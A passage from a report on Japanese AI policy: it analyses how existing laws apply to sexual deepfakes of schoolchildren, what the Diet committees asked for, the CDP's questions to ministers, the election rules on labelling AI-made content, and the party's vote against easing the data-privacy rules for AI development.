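Police had handled only 60 cases in the first half of 2025. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, because schools and police were warning pupils about sexual deepfakes by early 2026. The figures also leave out victims who never went to the police. In 88 of the 114 cases in 2025, investigators could not establish how the suspect had made the image, and they confirmed the use of generative AI in 24.

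In one case from 2025, a junior high school boy used AI to turn a girl's social media photos into nude images and sold them to other boys. In another, a man who made sexual images for a fee altered a girl's picture at a high school boy's request, then posted the result online with the boy's consent. A school assistant gave girls' photos from a graduation album to someone who turned them into sexual images and posted them. Someone a junior high school boy had met on social media made a sexual image of him and threatened to spread it unless he paid.

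### A pupil's photograph

Suppose a 15-year-old boy copies a classmate's photo from her social media account and uses an app to make her look naked. He keeps the image on his phone, then sends it to a few friends in a group chat, and one of them posts it publicly. Four criminal laws may apply to these acts.

| Law | Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Child pornography law | Possessing sexual images of a child for sexual purposes, or sharing them | One year in prison or 1 million yen for possession; five years, 5 million yen or both for sharing publicly |
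| Obscenity (Penal Code, Article 175) | Distributing obscene images to the public or to many people | Two years, 2.5 million yen or both |
| Defamation (Penal Code, Article 230) | Publicly making a factual claim that damages someone's reputation | Three years or 500,000 yen |
| "Revenge porn" law of 2014 | Publicly sharing private sexual images of an identifiable person | Three years or 500,000 yen |

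Only the child pornography law could apply while the image is still on the boy's phone. It covers depictions of the body or pose of a child under 18, and in 2020 the Supreme Court confirmed that the child must be real. That case involved computer graphics based on nude photographs of a real girl. The boy's image, by contrast, combines a real girl's face with a body generated by the app.

A prosecutor could argue that the image shows a real, recognisable child naked and harms her much as a photograph would. The defence could reply that she was never in that pose, and that courts should not stretch a criminal law beyond its wording. Officials have been cautious. Chiba Prefecture tells parents and teachers that merely making or possessing sexual deepfakes of real pupils "may" break the child pornography law.

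The obscenity law can apply whether or not the body is real. But the image has to be explicit enough to count as obscene, and a picture of the girl in her underwear might not be. Sending it to a few friends may also fall short of distribution to the public. The friend who posts it is more clearly at risk of prosecution. Because the law protects public morals, the girl's consent does not affect whether the act is a crime.

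Defamation fits the harm to the victim more closely, since a realistic image implies that she posed naked. But the defence could argue that the image made no factual claim about her if everyone who saw it knew it was fake. Prosecutors also need a criminal complaint from the victim or someone entitled to act for her, normally within six months of learning who was responsible. A girl may not want to file one against a classmate she has to see every day.

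The revenge porn law probably does not apply, because it covers images made by photographing a person's naked body or sexual conduct. The girl would then also miss out on that law's faster removal procedure, which lets a platform remove a private sexual image without liability to the user who posted it after giving that user two days to object, instead of the usual seven.

The largest platforms have been subject to stricter rules under the Information Distribution Platform Act since April 2025. They must accept removal requests from people whose rights a post has infringed and normally reply within seven days. They may still leave the post up, and the rules do not cover private group chats or small websites.

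At 15, the boy would normally go before a family court, and a child under 14 can't be criminally punished. The police agency reports that its officers make arrests for defamation or distributing obscene material in some cases and give guidance or warnings in others, taking the victim's feelings into account. It does not give the number of arrests. The girl could also sue for damages, although a judgment would not retrieve copies already shared.

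The AI Promotion Act adds little for the woman in the image. It creates no offence and gives her no right to have the image removed. Officials could advise the app's operator to block the undressing of real people, but the operator could ignore them. The Act was more useful for investigating the problem, as the 2025 study showed, though even there cloud companies had disabled most of the apps under their own terms of use.

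### What the committees asked for on deepfakes

In point 4 of the lower-house resolution, the Cabinet Committee asked the government to enforce existing laws strictly against deepfake pornography, particularly where it used images of children. The committee also asked the government to protect victims and strengthen its requests to website operators to remove illegal content. It asked the government to study how to make these measures more effective and act on the results.

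The upper-house committee repeated these requests in point 5 of its resolution. It also asked the government to reduce the burden on victims who file criminal complaints and to prevent harm through education. Reducing that burden would matter in the pupil's case because defamation cannot be prosecuted without a complaint.

The removal request covers "illegal" content, but it is often uncertain whether an AI-made image is illegal. Neither committee specifically asked for a new offence or a ban on undressing apps, which would have dealt with that uncertainty more directly. The government could still have chosen either after the study the committees requested.

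Preventive education was one of the easier requests to meet. On 12 March 2026, the education ministry asked education boards and schools to use new materials on sexual deepfakes. It warned that pupils were becoming offenders as well as victims, and that images from school events and graduation albums were among those at risk. The police, the Cabinet Office, the Children and Families Agency and the education ministry also warn pupils in a leaflet that undressing someone in a picture may be a crime and that an image shared in a group chat can never be fully deleted. The leaflet includes telephone helplines for victims.

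Most suspects came from the victim's own school, so it made sense to aim the campaign at pupils. It doesn't seem to have stopped cases from rising in the first half of 2026, but those figures include the months before the campaign reached schools. Education does little to stop adults who make such images for money.

### A CDP member's questions after the Act passed

The CDP's Makiko Kishi raised the issue of sexual deepfakes in an upper-house special committee on 28 November 2025, six months after the Act became law. According to the minutes on her website, she asked the AI minister, Kimi Onoda, what the government would do in response to the Article 16 study, or whether it was still undecided.

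Onoda repeated the study's findings and said the government had set up a group of ministries, led by the Children and Families Agency, in August to discuss protecting young people online. The Cabinet Office had given the group the results and was urging the ministries to consider what measures were needed. Onoda announced no new measures and proposed no change in the law. Kishi asked for quick action, especially for children, but did not press for a new offence either.

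Kishi then turned to false information. Bears had become a threat to life in northern Japan, and fake videos were circulating, including one of an elderly woman driving off a bear with a stick. Kishi feared such videos would lead people to believe bears were safe to approach. Onoda called spreading false videos highly inappropriate, with or without AI, and said the government would encourage responsible use through its forthcoming guidelines. Kishi said a law might become necessary.

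In the same session, Kishi asked how the government would avoid unfair treatment when public bodies used AI to make decisions. Kishi, a former local government employee, gave the example of welfare claims, where staff may need to visit a household and hear about its circumstances. The digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, answered that people had to remain involved in such decisions. He cited the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, which he described as the Japanese government's position.

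This answer is also relevant to the CDP's other complaint, that the bill had no principle of human-centred AI. The government had already accepted the principle, so leaving it out of the Act was less of a loss than the party implied. But a welfare claimant would have a weaker case relying on a policy document than on a law.

### Work, personal data and likeness

The resolutions cover several other harms to individuals, mostly in general terms. Both committees asked the government to protect personal data when public bodies and businesses use AI, and the upper-house committee also raised jobs, discrimination and false information.

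The Cabinet Office's second study is relevant to discrimination at work. One survey it cited found that 22% of Japanese people in their early twenties who had looked for work had been interviewed by an AI system. Another found that 11% of employers in Japan used AI in staff appraisal, against 36% in the European Union and 90% in the United States. The officials found no major problems in Japan so far, but they had interviewed only a few leading developers and companies using the systems. They acknowledged that some newer interview systems might not be designed with enough attention to fairness. A rejected applicant may also have no way of knowing that an AI system was biased.

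The committees used the last point of each resolution to ask the government to study how to deal with AI that infringes intellectual property or publicity rights, with new legislation if necessary. The upper-house committee added that the government should take particular care to protect rights holders. Publicity rights protect the commercial value of a famous person's name or face. They could help a singer whose likeness appears in an AI-made advertisement, but would do little for the pupil, whose face has no commercial value. She would have to rely on her rights to privacy, reputation and control over her own image.

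### AI labels in elections

Lawmakers went further on false information in elections with a 2026 law that amended both the election law and the Information Distribution Platform Act. According to the official summary, people who distribute online material containing AI-made or AI-altered images or video will have to label it. The rule exempts minor edits, as well as illustrations and animations that viewers would not mistake for real footage. Internet users must also avoid publishing falsehoods or distorted facts about candidates in ways that damage the fairness of an election.

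The changes to the election law take effect on 1 March 2027. The 2026 law also requires large platforms to reduce the harm from content that could make an election unfair and to report on their efforts each year. The internal affairs minister will issue guidelines for the platforms.

This is a binding duty, unlike the AI Promotion Act's guidelines, but it probably would not cover Kishi's bear videos or the pupil's image, because neither concerns an election. A label would also do little for the pupil, because people who share a sexual image of her can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

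The CDP's role in the 2026 law is unclear. The party took part in cross-party talks on election campaigning in 2025. According to its 2025 Diet report, those talks led to a bill sponsored by seven parties on matters such as keeping campaign posters decent.

### The vote against easier data rules

In July 2026 the CDP voted against a bill revising Japan's personal data rules to help AI development. The bill allows businesses and others to collect personal data and pass it on without people's consent, provided that they use it only for statistical analysis or AI development. It also strengthens safeguards against misuse. Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* reports that the upper house passed the bill on 10 July with the votes of the LDP-led coalition, the DPP and Team Mirai, a small opposition party. Komeito, the right-wing populist party Sanseito and the JCP joined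 the CDP in voting against it. The four parties argued that the revision could still disadvantage the public.

The 2025 law, which the CDP supported, left people's existing rights intact. The 2026 revision removed a consent requirement that protected people, in return for benefits that would go first to AI developers. A party worried about harm to individuals could reasonably support the 2025 law and oppose the revision.

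Kishi had already raised a similar concern in November 2025, when she told Onoda that companies might use people's data without their knowledge on the grounds that it was only statistical, and that it could then be used for profiling. Onoda answered that the government's guidelines would cover privacy and that developers had to comply with the personal data law, which the Diet relaxed eight months later.

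The CDP's alliances may also have contributed to the change. Komeito supported the AI Promotion Act while in government, but by July 2026 it was in opposition and making policy jointly with the CDP. The CDP's votes were not decisive on either bill, so bargaining power does not explain the change.

The party did not always oppose bills that raised privacy concerns. In 2025, after negotiating two changes, it supported a bill that let investigators order telecom companies to hand over electronic data such as emails. One change set a one-year limit on orders that forbid a company to disclose such a request. The other added an instruction for investigators to take particular care not to collect personal information unrelated to the case. It is unclear whether the CDP sought similar changes to the 2026 data bill.

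The revision is due to take effect within two years of promulgation. Regulations and guidelines will set the detailed rules on how companies may use the exemption.
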